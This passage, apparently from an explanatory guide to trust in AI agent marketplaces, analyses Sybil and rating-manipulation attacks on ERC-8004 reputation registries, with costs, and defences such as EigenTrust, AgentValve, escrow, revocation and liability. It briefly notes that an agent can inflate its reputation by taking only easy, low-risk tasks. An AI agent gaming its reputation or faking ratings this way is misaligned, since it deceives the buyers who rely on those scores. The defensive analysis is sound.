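3. Each rating must come from a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings on the three blockchains came with neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task.
4. Manipulating the score must cost more than it brings in. The typical agent needed only one more top rating to bring its average above 90. The median cost of posting one was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

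On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Past income is only a rough guide to what a fraudster could gain. The small sum shows how little money depends on these scores so far, and Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone had lost money because of a manipulated score. A buyer that used such a score to decide on a €10,000 deposit would give fraudsters much more to gain.

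Merging scores from different blockchains could make matters worse. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would combine an agent's scores from every blockchain it operates on into one. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found almost no correlation between the two scores. They warn that combining scores before fixing each registry would spread manipulation from the weakest blockchain to the others.

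### How one rating can move an average

The registries' built-in summary is a plain average, and the software accepts ratings as large as 1 followed by 38 zeros, so an attacker can produce any average they want with a single rating.

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, so the ratings add up to nm. After one more rating, v, the mean is (nm + v) / (n + 1). To make this equal to a target τ, the attacker solves for v:

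v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The agent with the most ratings in the study had 1,552 of them, with a mean of 99.9. To bring that mean down to zero, an attacker needs to submit a single rating of 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. More honest ratings don't protect the agent, because the attacker can enter a more negative number.

Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 stops this attack but not a slower one that uses many top ratings. A supplier with n ratings that average m needs n(τ − m) / (100 − τ) ratings of 100, rounded up, to reach a target of τ. For example, a supplier with 10 ratings that average 60 needs 30 ratings of 100 to reach 90. Those 30 ratings cost about 8 cents at the median price on Base.

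A median, the middle value when all the ratings are in order, resists extreme values. Adding a rating of −155,000 to 1,552 ratings near 100 moves the middle by at most one place. But the median still counts each address as a separate rater, and creating addresses is free. If 1,553 new addresses each give a zero, more than half of the ratings are zeros, so the median is zero. On Base, this takes about $4.20 in fees, plus the small cost of sending each address some currency. Most agents would cost less to attack, because rated agents on Base have 4.3 ratings on average, and five zeros are enough to bring the median to zero for an agent with four ratings.

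### The designers' defence

ERC-8004's designers, De Rossi and colleagues, expected specialised services to calculate trust scores outside the blockchain. They never presented the raw average as a trust score. Ethereum's later text warns that a summary including all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and says that systems for rating reviewers are expected to emerge. In the version now in use, the summary function won't run unless the caller lists the reviewers to include. CryptoSlate describes the result as closer to a shared record from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can each compute their own scores.

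This protects well against the attack on the average, because the attacker's −155,000 has no effect on a buyer whose list doesn't include the attacker's address.

Xiong and colleagues, who showed their findings to the Ethereum team before publishing, reply that these defences are still mostly missing. They write that nobody has built the expected system for rating reviewers, and that choosing ratings by tag doesn't help when people use the same tag with different scales. Services that calculate scores elsewhere still start from the same unreliable ratings. They name one such service, Helixa, which ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base, but only Helixa's users benefit.

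The standard therefore leaves the manufacturer to choose the reviewers itself, and most of the available ones are addresses it knows nothing about.

### Why treating all reviewers alike can't work

A better formula can't solve the problem if it treats every address the same way. *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybil identities, apart from trivial functions that give everybody the same score. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. An average or a median over all reviewers is symmetric.

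The proof works by copying the honest ratings. Suppose 100 honest agents have rated one another and the best supplier among them scores 97. An attacker creates 100 identities and has them rate one another in the same way. Because the two groups have identical rating patterns, a symmetric function must give the copy of the best supplier the same score as the original, and the attacker can trade under the copy's name. If the honest group had posted 1,000 ratings, copying them on Base would cost about $2.70 in fees.

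The attacker can copy the ratings but not the manufacturer's years of buying from some of the honest agents. A reputation function that starts from agents somebody has chosen is asymmetric, and Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric functions resist Sybil identities.

### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

The best-known asymmetric method is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) designed for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off corrupt files as genuine. It gives more weight to the opinions of agents that are themselves trusted, in three steps:

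1. Each agent i counts its good dealings with agent j and subtracts the bad ones. If the result is negative, it becomes zero.
2. Agent i divides these numbers by their total, so that it has exactly 1 unit of trust to share out. The share it gives to j is c<sub>ij</sub>.
3. The system calculates everyone's overall trust, t, by repeating this formula until the values settle:

t<sub>j</sub> = (1 − a) × (the sum over all i of c<sub>ij</sub> × t<sub>i</sub>) + a × p<sub>j</sub>

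The last term makes the method asymmetric. A few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, share p equally, and p is zero for everyone else. The number a sets how much of the total trust goes back to these peers in each round.

Suppose a is 0.2 and an attacker has fooled some honest agents, so that 1 per cent of all the trust that honest agents give goes to the attacker's Sybil identities. The Sybil identities pass all of their trust to each other. Their combined share, S, then satisfies:

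S = 0.8 × [0.01 × (1 − S) + S]

This gives 3.8 per cent. The number of Sybil identities doesn't appear in the equation, so 10,000 of them would get no more trust in total than ten. Without the pre-trusted peers (a = 0), the only solution is S = 1. Trust would keep flowing to the attacker without returning until the attacker had all of it.

The protection depends on the choice of pre-trusted peers. If one of ten secretly belongs to the attacker, S rises from 3.8 to 13.5 per cent. Kamvar and colleagues stressed that no pre-trusted peer should belong to a malicious group.

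EigenTrust also discards warnings. It counts negative results as zero, so a cheated customer can stop giving a supplier trust but can't take away the trust others give it. This limits both malicious and honest complaints. A draft Ethereum standard for agents that endorse each other instead lets any agent issue a denial, which overrides everyone else's endorsements but only in that agent's own decisions.

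EigenTrust also needs agents that deal with and rate one another. The forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that they rarely do in ERC-8004's registries, where ordinary accounts wrote most of the ratings and few participants were connected.

### Turning trust into a limit on losses

Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to payments. In their system, AgentValve, each agent states how much money it will risk on another. A payment goes ahead only if a chain of these limits connects the payer to the payee with enough unused capacity for the amount. The system reserves that capacity while the deal is open, releases it if the payer reports a good or neutral result, and permanently removes it after a bad report.

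Suppose honest agents have extended two limits of €10 each to members of a fraudulent group. Every payment from an honest agent to the group has to pass through one of those two links, so honest agents can never have more than €20 at risk from the group. Its members can't raise that total by creating thousands of identities and extending each other limits of €1,000.

In simulations based on eight months of Ethereum transactions in 2026, losses stayed within the limit with as many as 10,000 Sybil identities. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. Nobody has yet tested the system with real fraudsters. It also has no way to check whether the two €10 limits were wise, and a fraudster who behaves well for a while can earn larger limits. The network starts from a set of agents that Zhang and colleagues call TrustRoots and assume to be honest, so somebody has to pick them, as with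 EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers.

### Cheap names and the price newcomers pay

A bad reputation matters only to someone who has to keep it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can freely drop a name and return under a new one. Nobody can tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so both get the same treatment. If newcomers were treated as well as established members, people would always gain by cheating and starting again.

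In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers pay dues, meaning they accept worse treatment until they have built up a record. Suppose an established supplier makes a profit of €400 an order and can gain €5,000 by cheating once. If buyers insist on lower prices from newcomers, so that a new supplier makes only €100 on each of its first 20 orders, starting again under a new name costs €6,000, more than the supplier gains by cheating. But every honest newcomer also loses the €6,000, and some good suppliers won't enter the market. Friedman and Resnick found that no other arrangement produces substantially more cooperation while names are free.

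They considered two ways to reduce this burden. One is an entry fee, which works like dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich fraudster may exclude a poor honest supplier. The other is a free identifier that each person can get only once and can't replace. This stops people from starting again under a new identifier, but an authority has to recognise those who have applied before. AgentValve uses a fee, which a new provider pays to a TrustRoot to get its first limit.

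### Real customers, misleading records

Even when every reviewer is a separate person or firm, a good record can mislead the buyer.

Two real businesses can agree to give each other good ratings. A check for Sybil identities won't catch this, because the businesses have different owners and separate sources of money. They may even buy from each other so that a real payment backs each rating. A buyer can look for pairs or small rings whose good ratings come mostly from one another, but firms that trade regularly for honest reasons will show the same pattern.

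Customers can also lie about a good supplier. A rival could place a small order, receive it and report that nothing came. In ERC-8004, anyone can attach a response to a rating, such as evidence of a refund, but the rating stays. AgentValve limits the damage by making a bad report use up the reporter's standing, which it can build only by paying honest agents. If chains have at most four links, €1 paid to honest agents lets an attacker destroy at most €3 of the limits that honest agents have extended to each other. Destroying €30,000 of these limits therefore takes at least €10,000 in purchases. This deters attackers, though they keep whatever they bought.

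An owner can sell an identity together with its record. ERC-8004 makes this easy, because each agent is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings stay with it. Xiong and colleagues note that a transfer clears the agent's registered payment address, and the transfer is public. A cautious customer could therefore count only the ratings since the last transfer. But many transfers are innocent. For example, one account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses. Some sales also leave no record of a transfer, because the seller can hand over the private key or sell the whole company.

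The hardest case is a supplier that builds a good record to cheat once. It could lose €10 on each of 50 small orders, €500 in all, then take a €30,000 deposit and disappear. The customers would be real and their ratings true, so no aggregation formula could detect the plan. The manufacturer should compare the deposit with the largest one the supplier has handled honestly, and with what the supplier would lose by disappearing. If the supplier makes €5,000 a year and values each year's profit at 0.9 of the previous year's, as the laboratory did in the earlier example, its future business is worth €45,000 and it would do better to deliver, unless it already plans to close.

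### Whom the defences ask the buyer to trust

| Defence | How an attacker gets round it | Whom the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of payment | Pay its own identities and get the money back | Whoever confirms that customer and supplier are separate |
| A stake that dishonest reviewers lose | Risk the stake when the gain is larger | Whoever decides which ratings were dishonest |
| One rating per verified person or firm | Borrow or buy other people's identities | Whoever verifies identities |
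| Ratings from chosen reviewers only | Bribe or deceive a chosen reviewer | The reviewers, and whoever chose them |

Proof of payment has not helped in ERC-8004 so far, because reviewers can enter anything in that field. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6 per cent of the ratings that claimed a payment, the same share as among those without evidence. They recommend that the registry check each claim against an actual payment. This would exclude people who had never paid anybody, but a supplier could still buy from itself using other addresses it controls. On a marketplace that takes a 5 per cent commission, €200,000 of fake sales would cost the supplier €10,000. Without a commission, they would cost little more than the transaction fees.

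Stakes make thousands of throwaway ratings expensive. If each one requires a €50 deposit, the 30 false ratings that cost 8 cents in the earlier example would tie up €1,500. But the attacker gets the money back unless somebody proves the ratings false, and the people who judge such disputes need to be honest and able to find out what happened. Honest customers also risk losing their deposits. Someone who has already lost a deposit to a supplier may not want to put up another €50 to report it.

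Choosing the reviewers is the only defence in the table that a buyer can apply today without anyone else's help. The manufacturer could start with its bank, its trade association and the firms it already buys from, and count the suppliers that they have paid and would use again. Each step beyond them adds a party whose judgement the manufacturer hasn't tested. This is in effect another trust list, of customers instead of laboratories, and it will favour established suppliers over good new ones.

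If nobody on the list has dealt with the supplier, its average of 97 from 400 unknown accounts should hardly change the manufacturer's mind. Suppose 90 per cent of sound agents have a score that high and, because ratings are cheap, 80 per cent of unsound agents have bought one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, which raises a 50 per cent chance that the supplier's agent is sound to 53 per cent.

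## Setting limits, expiry and redress after accepting a credential

Whether the manufacturer should pay the deposit depends on how much it would gain from a good deal and lose from a bad one, as well as on the chance that the supplier's agent is sound. Knowing that this chance is 53 per cent, or even 98 per cent, isn't enough to decide.

### The largest loss worth risking

Suppose a good deal gains the buyer g, a bad one loses it L, and the chance that the agent is sound is p. The deal is worthwhile on average if p × g is greater than (1 − p) × L. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives a limit on the loss:

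L < g × odds that the agent is sound

Suppose a small order would save the manufacturer $50 compared with its usual supplier.

| Evidence about the agent | Likelihood ratio | Limit if half of such agents are sound | Limit if one in ten is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety credential from a laboratory that tests everyone | 47.5 | $2,375 | $264 |
| The same, but with 20 per cent of applicants passed unchecked | 4.4 | $222 | $25 |
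| A pass that may have taken 20 attempts | 3.0 | $150 | $17 |
| No credential | 1 | $50 | $6 |

At the limit of $2,375, the buyer only breaks even, because its $2,375 losses on 2.1 per cent of deals cancel out its $50 gains on the other 97.9 per cent. With half as much at risk, it would make about $24 per deal on average.

The gain, g, is the saving over the next-best option, not the value of the parts. L includes the cost of any delay as well as the deposit. The formula assumes that the buyer can absorb the loss, so if one bad deal would bankrupt a firm, it needs a lower limit.

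Besides a limit on each deal, the buying agent needs a cap on the total it has at risk with each operator and each issuer, because many deals can fail at once. If it risks $2,375 on each of 40 suppliers with credentials from the same laboratory, it could lose $95,000 if that laboratory has been selling passes. One fraudster could also be running all 40 suppliers. The buying agent should keep its limits private, because a fraudster who knows that the limit is $2,375 will ask for $2,300.

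### Harm to people outside the deal

The formula counts only the buyer's gains and losses. If the parts are for bus brakes, a failure hurts passengers who never agreed to the risk and get no share of the $50. The manufacturer could add the passengers' losses to L, but a company that couldn't pay the full compensation has a financial reason to count only what it could pay. The formula also stops being useful when the possible harm is very large. If a failure would do $10 million of harm, the manufacturer needs odds of 200,000 to 1, and no laboratory could test enough agents to measure an error rate that small.

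Some issuers exclude such uses altogether. The certificate authority Sectigo bars anyone from relying on its certificates where a failure could lead directly to death, injury or severe environmental damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, proposes "safety floors", checks that nobody may skip to save time or money. For the brake parts, a safety floor might require an engineer to test a sample from every batch, whatever credentials the supplier's agent holds.

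### Graduated authority

Tomašev and colleagues describe graduated authority, in which an agent gets more freedom as evidence of its trustworthiness grows. An agent that has earned little trust faces strict constraints, such as mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while one with a strong reputation works with minimal intervention. They define reputation as an agent's public record and trust as a private threshold that depends on the task, so a supplier with an excellent record may still fall below the threshold for a very large deposit.

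They treat permissions similarly. An agent with a safety certification or a good enough score can get standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they consider a static credential insufficient. The agent gets access for one task only, and a person may have to approve it. Automatic "circuit breakers" cancel an agent's permissions, including any it has passed on to other agents, if its reputation drops suddenly or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour. The manufacturer could set a similar rule that freezes all payments to a supplier when one delivery is ten days late.

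The paper proposes a framework but lets users choose the size of the caps. One way to set them is to work from the loss limit. Suppose half of new suppliers are sound and deliver every small order. Of the unsound half, nine in ten have a 50% chance of delivering each small order, and the rest are fraudsters who deliver every small order while they wait for a large deposit.

| Small orders delivered, with none missed | Likelihood ratio | Loss limit |
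|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $50 |
| 1 | 1.8 | $91 |
| 3 | 4.7 | $235 |
| 5 | 7.8 | $390 |
| 10 | 9.9 | $496 |

The limit never exceeds $500, however many small orders the supplier delivers. A tenth of unsound suppliers always deliver small orders, so the ratio can't exceed 10, just as a lax issuer's ratio can't exceed 1/c. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can similarly inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. To go above $500, the manufacturer needs a different type of evidence, such as large orders the supplier has delivered to firms the manufacturer knows.

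Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests end up approving them without looking closely. The manufacturer should therefore seek staff approval only for payments above the cap or outside the usual pattern.

### Trials and escrow for newcomers

A new supplier with no credentials and no customers starts with a limit of $50, or $6 if only one newcomer in ten is sound. A trial order can justify a larger risk because the manufacturer also learns which suppliers to use later. For example, a sound newcomer might go on to fill 20 orders that save $50 each, or $1,000 in all, while an unsound one would keep a $40 prepayment and disappear.

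If half of 100 newcomers are sound, the manufacturer gains $50,000 and loses $2,000 by trying them all, so turning them all away would cost it $48,000. If only ten are sound, turning them all away would still cost it $6,400. Trials are worthwhile unless fewer than about 4 per cent of newcomers are sound.

That could happen quickly, because a buyer known to prepay $40 to strangers will attract people with many Sybil identities. The manufacturer can limit this risk by allowing one trial per verified company and setting a monthly budget for trials. Refusing all newcomers would be simpler, but honest ones, who already have to accept worse terms, could then never build a record with the manufacturer.

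Escrow reduces the buyer's possible loss but does not improve the evidence about the agent. A third party holds the buyer's money and releases it to the supplier when the goods arrive. Suppose an order would save the manufacturer $600 and the supplier wants a $10,000 deposit. Without escrow, the order is worthwhile only if the chance that the agent is sound is at least 94 per cent, or odds of about 17 to 1. If escrow would return all but $1,000 of the deposit, the required chance falls to 63 per cent, or odds of about 1.7 to 1.

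The buyer should choose the escrow service, because a fraudster can set up a fake one. Escrow also withholds the deposit from an honest supplier that needs it to buy steel. The two sides could agree to release a small part of the money at the start, but the buyer should treat that part as unprotected.

A smart contract, rather than a company, can hold the money. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes one that serves as agreement, escrow agent and court, and pays an agent once the contract's code has verified a proof that the work is complete. This suits computations, which software can check. But software can't confirm on its own that a crate has reached a factory, so somebody has to report it, and that person may lie.

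Tomašev and colleagues add a financial stake, which the supplier puts up before starting, and a procedure for disputes. The contract treats the job as successful unless the buyer objects within a set period and puts up a matching bond. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract then releases the stake or takes it away.

The stake can be much smaller if the payment is also held in escrow. Suppose the payment is $10,000 and the panel recognises a false delivery 80 per cent of the time. A supplier that cheats would collect the payment 20 per cent of the time, worth $2,000 on average, and lose its stake the rest of the time, so any stake above $2,500 makes cheating unprofitable. If the supplier already had the payment and could lose only its stake, the stake would have to exceed $12,500.

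### How issuers withdraw credentials

A credential that was sound when the buyer accepted it can become worthless before the next order, for example if somebody steals the supplier's key. The buyer can find out in two ways, and finding out matters less if the credential expires soon after it is issued.

An issuer can publish a revocation list of all the credentials it has withdrawn. The buyer downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which supplier the buyer is interested in. But the list can go out of date between downloads. If the buyer downloads it each morning and the issuer revokes a stolen credential at noon, the thief can still use it with that buyer until the next morning.

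In a live status check, the buyer's software queries the issuer about one credential at the moment of the deal. The answer is more current, but the software needs a rule for when no answer comes. Websites long used a live check called OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol). Most OCSP software "fails open", meaning it accepts the certificate anyway, according to Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service*. A thief who can block the check can then keep using a revoked certificate. Software that refuses the certificate instead is safer, but an outage at the issuer then stops honest deals too. Helme writes in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025* that website owners didn't want their sites to depend on a service they didn't control.

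Live checks also show the issuer who is dealing with whom. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues more web certificates than anyone else, turned off OCSP, its live-check service, in August 2025 mainly for this reason. The service answered about 340 billion requests a month at its peak (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Each request showed the issuer which website somebody at a particular network address was visiting. A laboratory that answered live checks would learn which manufacturers were about to buy from which suppliers.

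Short-lived credentials expire before a thief can do much damage with them, even if nobody notices the theft. Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). But holders have to keep renewing short-lived credentials, and if the issuer is offline for a week, every honest holder of a 160-hour credential loses it.

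The manufacturer can set stricter rules for larger payments. A day-old list is good enough for a $50 order, but before paying a large deposit, the manufacturer's software should fetch a fresh list and refuse to pay if it can't get one.

### The shortening of web certificates

The web is moving towards shorter lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum in three steps:

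| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time a stolen key would stay usable without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days |

The last column assumes that a theft is equally likely on any day of the certificate's life.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives reasons for keeping certificate lifetimes short. A certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued, and the longer it lasts, the more likely those facts are to have changed. Expiry needs no further action by the issuer, while revocation works only if several parties act, and it often comes late even when the rules set a deadline.

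All four browser makers and 25 of the 30 issuers that voted supported the change, and the other five abstained. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* includes the abstainers' reasons. TWCA thought the cut from 100 days to 47 was too drastic, since nobody could show how much risk the longer period carried. IdenTrust supported automation but doubted the benefit for certificates that also state which organisation owns a website, which Helme takes to involve more manual work. IdenTrust's objection matters for AI agents because testing an agent's safety is more like investigating a company than automatically checking that somebody controls a domain.

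A new certificate can also rely on an old check. From 2029, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* allow an issuer to reuse proof of domain control for only 10 days, but information about the customer's identity for 398 days. On its last day, a 47-day certificate could rely on identity information that is 445 days old. A laboratory could likewise re-sign a safety credential every week without repeating the test. The buyer should look for the date of the test as well as the date of the signature.

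### When a changed agent needs a new test

Yearly certificates are a poor fit for agents that change often. If the supplier changes its agent every month, the version the laboratory tested is in use for only one of the twelve months the certificate covers.

How much this matters depends on how risky the changes are, for which there seems to be no published figure. Suppose each monthly change has a 3 per cent chance of making a sound agent unsound and never repairs an unsound one. For the best credential in the first table, with half of applicants sound, the limit falls quickly:

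| Changes since the test | Chance the agent is sound | Loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | $2,375 |
| 1 | 95.0% | $950 |
| 3 | 89.4% | $421 |
| 6 | 81.6% | $221 |
| 11 | 70.1% | $117 |

After six months, a credential from an honest laboratory is worth no more than a new one from a laboratory that passes a fifth of its applicants without checking them. Quarterly tests, such as those AIUC-1 requires, would allow at most two untested changes and keep the limit above $580.

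Monthly tests would be better still, but they may cost too much. If each full test costs €2,000, as in the earlier example, twelve cost €24,000 a year, which is more than the €20,000 of profit that the credential brought in. The laboratory can save money by repeating only the parts that a change affects:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | The whole test |
| A new tool or a wider permission, such as taking payments | Everything the agent can do with it, including attacks that try to misuse it |
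| A new source of outside text, such as customers' emails | Prompt-injection tests |
| New instructions on prices, refunds or delivery promises | Tests of honest dealing |
| A new operator | Identity checks, and the whole test unless the laboratory can confirm that nothing else has changed |
| A newly published type of attack, with no change to the agent | Tests against that attack |
| Corrected spelling or a new greeting | A short random sample |

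To enforce this, the laboratory can put a hash of the model version, instructions and tool list into the credential, which then covers only an agent with the same hash. An operator could lie about its agent's hash, so the method needs outside evidence, such as the hardware attestation described earlier. The credential should also name a fixed version of the model. Otherwise Company X could update the model on its servers and change the supplier's agent without the supplier knowing.

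Sometimes a credential fails through no fault of its holder, as it did for DigiNotar's customers. The manufacturer could then keep dealing with the supplier, but at a newcomer's limit, until the supplier gets a new credential.

### Who pays when a certified agent does harm

If the parts never arrive, the manufacturer's first claim is against the supplier, under their contract. If the supplier's agent passed the order to another company's agent, Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the chain of contracts, so that the manufacturer claims against the supplier and the supplier against its subcontractor. For long chains they suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person it acts for. If an agent accepts liability, a claimant can recover only as much as the agent's operator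 can pay.

The buyer can also try to recover the loss from the issuer, but warranties on web certificates suggest that it won't recover much. Comodo offered a warranty to people who relied on its certificates, but only for online card payments, and only where Comodo had failed to follow its own validation rules. It capped the payment for each transaction and the total for each certificate, and it paid claims in the order they arrived until that total ran out. A laboratory with the same terms would owe the buyer nothing if it had tested the agent properly. If it had skipped the test, the buyer would have to prove that to recover anything.

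Some issuers cap their liability at low amounts. The CA/Browser Forum's *Limitation of Liability and Indemnification*, a 2017 draft on its mailing list, would have let issuers of the most thoroughly checked certificates limit their liability to $2,000 per person who relied on a certificate and $100,000 for all claims on that certificate. If 100 buyers each lost $10,000 through one false certificate, they would recover $1,000 each. The buyer should read the laboratory's cap before relying on its credential and leave any loss above the cap in L.

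Insurance can cover part of the rest. The premium has to cover the expected loss and the insurer's costs, so insurance doesn't make a bad deal worthwhile. In the first example, a 2.1 per cent chance of losing $2,375 costs $49 on average, so the premium would probably exceed the $50 gain. Insurance is more useful for a deposit that the manufacturer could not afford to lose. The premium is also evidence of the risk, since an insurer that wants $1,000 to cover a $10,000 deposit may think the chance of non-delivery is close to 10 per cent.

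The manufacturer needs a policy that covers its own loss. A supplier's liability insurance pays when the supplier is legally responsible for an accident or a mistake, and commonly excludes deliberate fraud.

### Proving what two agents agreed

A claim against anyone requires a record of the deal, and two agents may have reached it in seconds with no person watching. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, and the company Integra Ledger launched an open standard for such records, with Google and IBM among the contributors. The Legal Context Protocol works in four steps:

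1. The supplier publishes a file at a standard address on its website, with a link to its terms.
2. The buying agent downloads the terms and compares their hash with the one quoted for the deal.
3. If they match and the terms are acceptable, it pays, and the hash goes into the payment record.
4. Both sides keep a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either can recompute the hash and show which terms applied.

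The parties can also choose the governing law and how to settle disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* claims only that the protocol makes an agreement provable, not enforceable. The association has an interest here, since its own arbitrators may hear some of the disputes.

A supplier can follow the Legal Context Protocol's standard while offering very little redress. *The Standard*, in a pre-launch version, requires only the link to the terms and makes the dispute resolution fields optional. The terms themselves could state that deposits are never refundable. The buying agent should therefore refuse to pay a deposit unless the terms name a registered company, a governing law and a way to settle disputes that the manufacturer has approved in advance.

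Faster procedures are at an early stage. The IETF's *ADRP* (2026), an individual's draft rather than an adopted internet standard, would let an agent flag a problem, but only the person or company it acts for could file a binding complaint, for a fee. An arbitrator would sign a ruling that releases, refunds or splits the money in escrow. The American Arbitration Association already has an AI arbitrator, but at its launch it handled only two-party construction cases based solely on documents, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026).

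### Why penalties have to reach the operator

Xu proposes that agents pledge their reputation as collateral and lose it if they break a deal. This deters an operator only if a new reputation is hard to build.

Suppose an operator runs 50 copies of a sales agent under different names, and each collects a $2,000 deposit before its victim complains. The operator takes $100,000. Banning each name after its first fraud barely hurts the operator, which had no further use for the name. If it also forfeited a single $2,500 stake, it would still keep $97,500. The stake therefore has to grow with the total deposits the operator's agents hold.

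To apply such a rule, buyers and issuers need to know which agents belong to the same operator. A credential can include the operator's company registration number, which stays the same when an agent is renamed. If the laboratory finds that an operator has committed fraud, it should revoke the credentials of all that operator's agents. If it finds an innocent fault, it needs to suspend only the copies that share the faulty model, instructions or tool.

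The setting determines who can impose a penalty. When the members of a marketplace have agreed to common rules, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call federated governance, the marketplace can hold the stakes and expel an operator with all its agents. On the open internet nobody can do this, so the manufacturer has to arrange a stake or escrow before it pays.

A company can disappear too, if a fraudster registers one with no assets, collects a few deposits and lets it go bankrupt. A court judgment against it is then worthless. The manufacturer can ask the company's owner or parent company for a guarantee. Suing a supplier abroad over a $2,000 loss would probably cost more than it recovered, so the only realistic redress is money that the supplier can't reach. A lawsuit may be worthwhile for a $200,000 loss if the company behind the agent has assets to pay.
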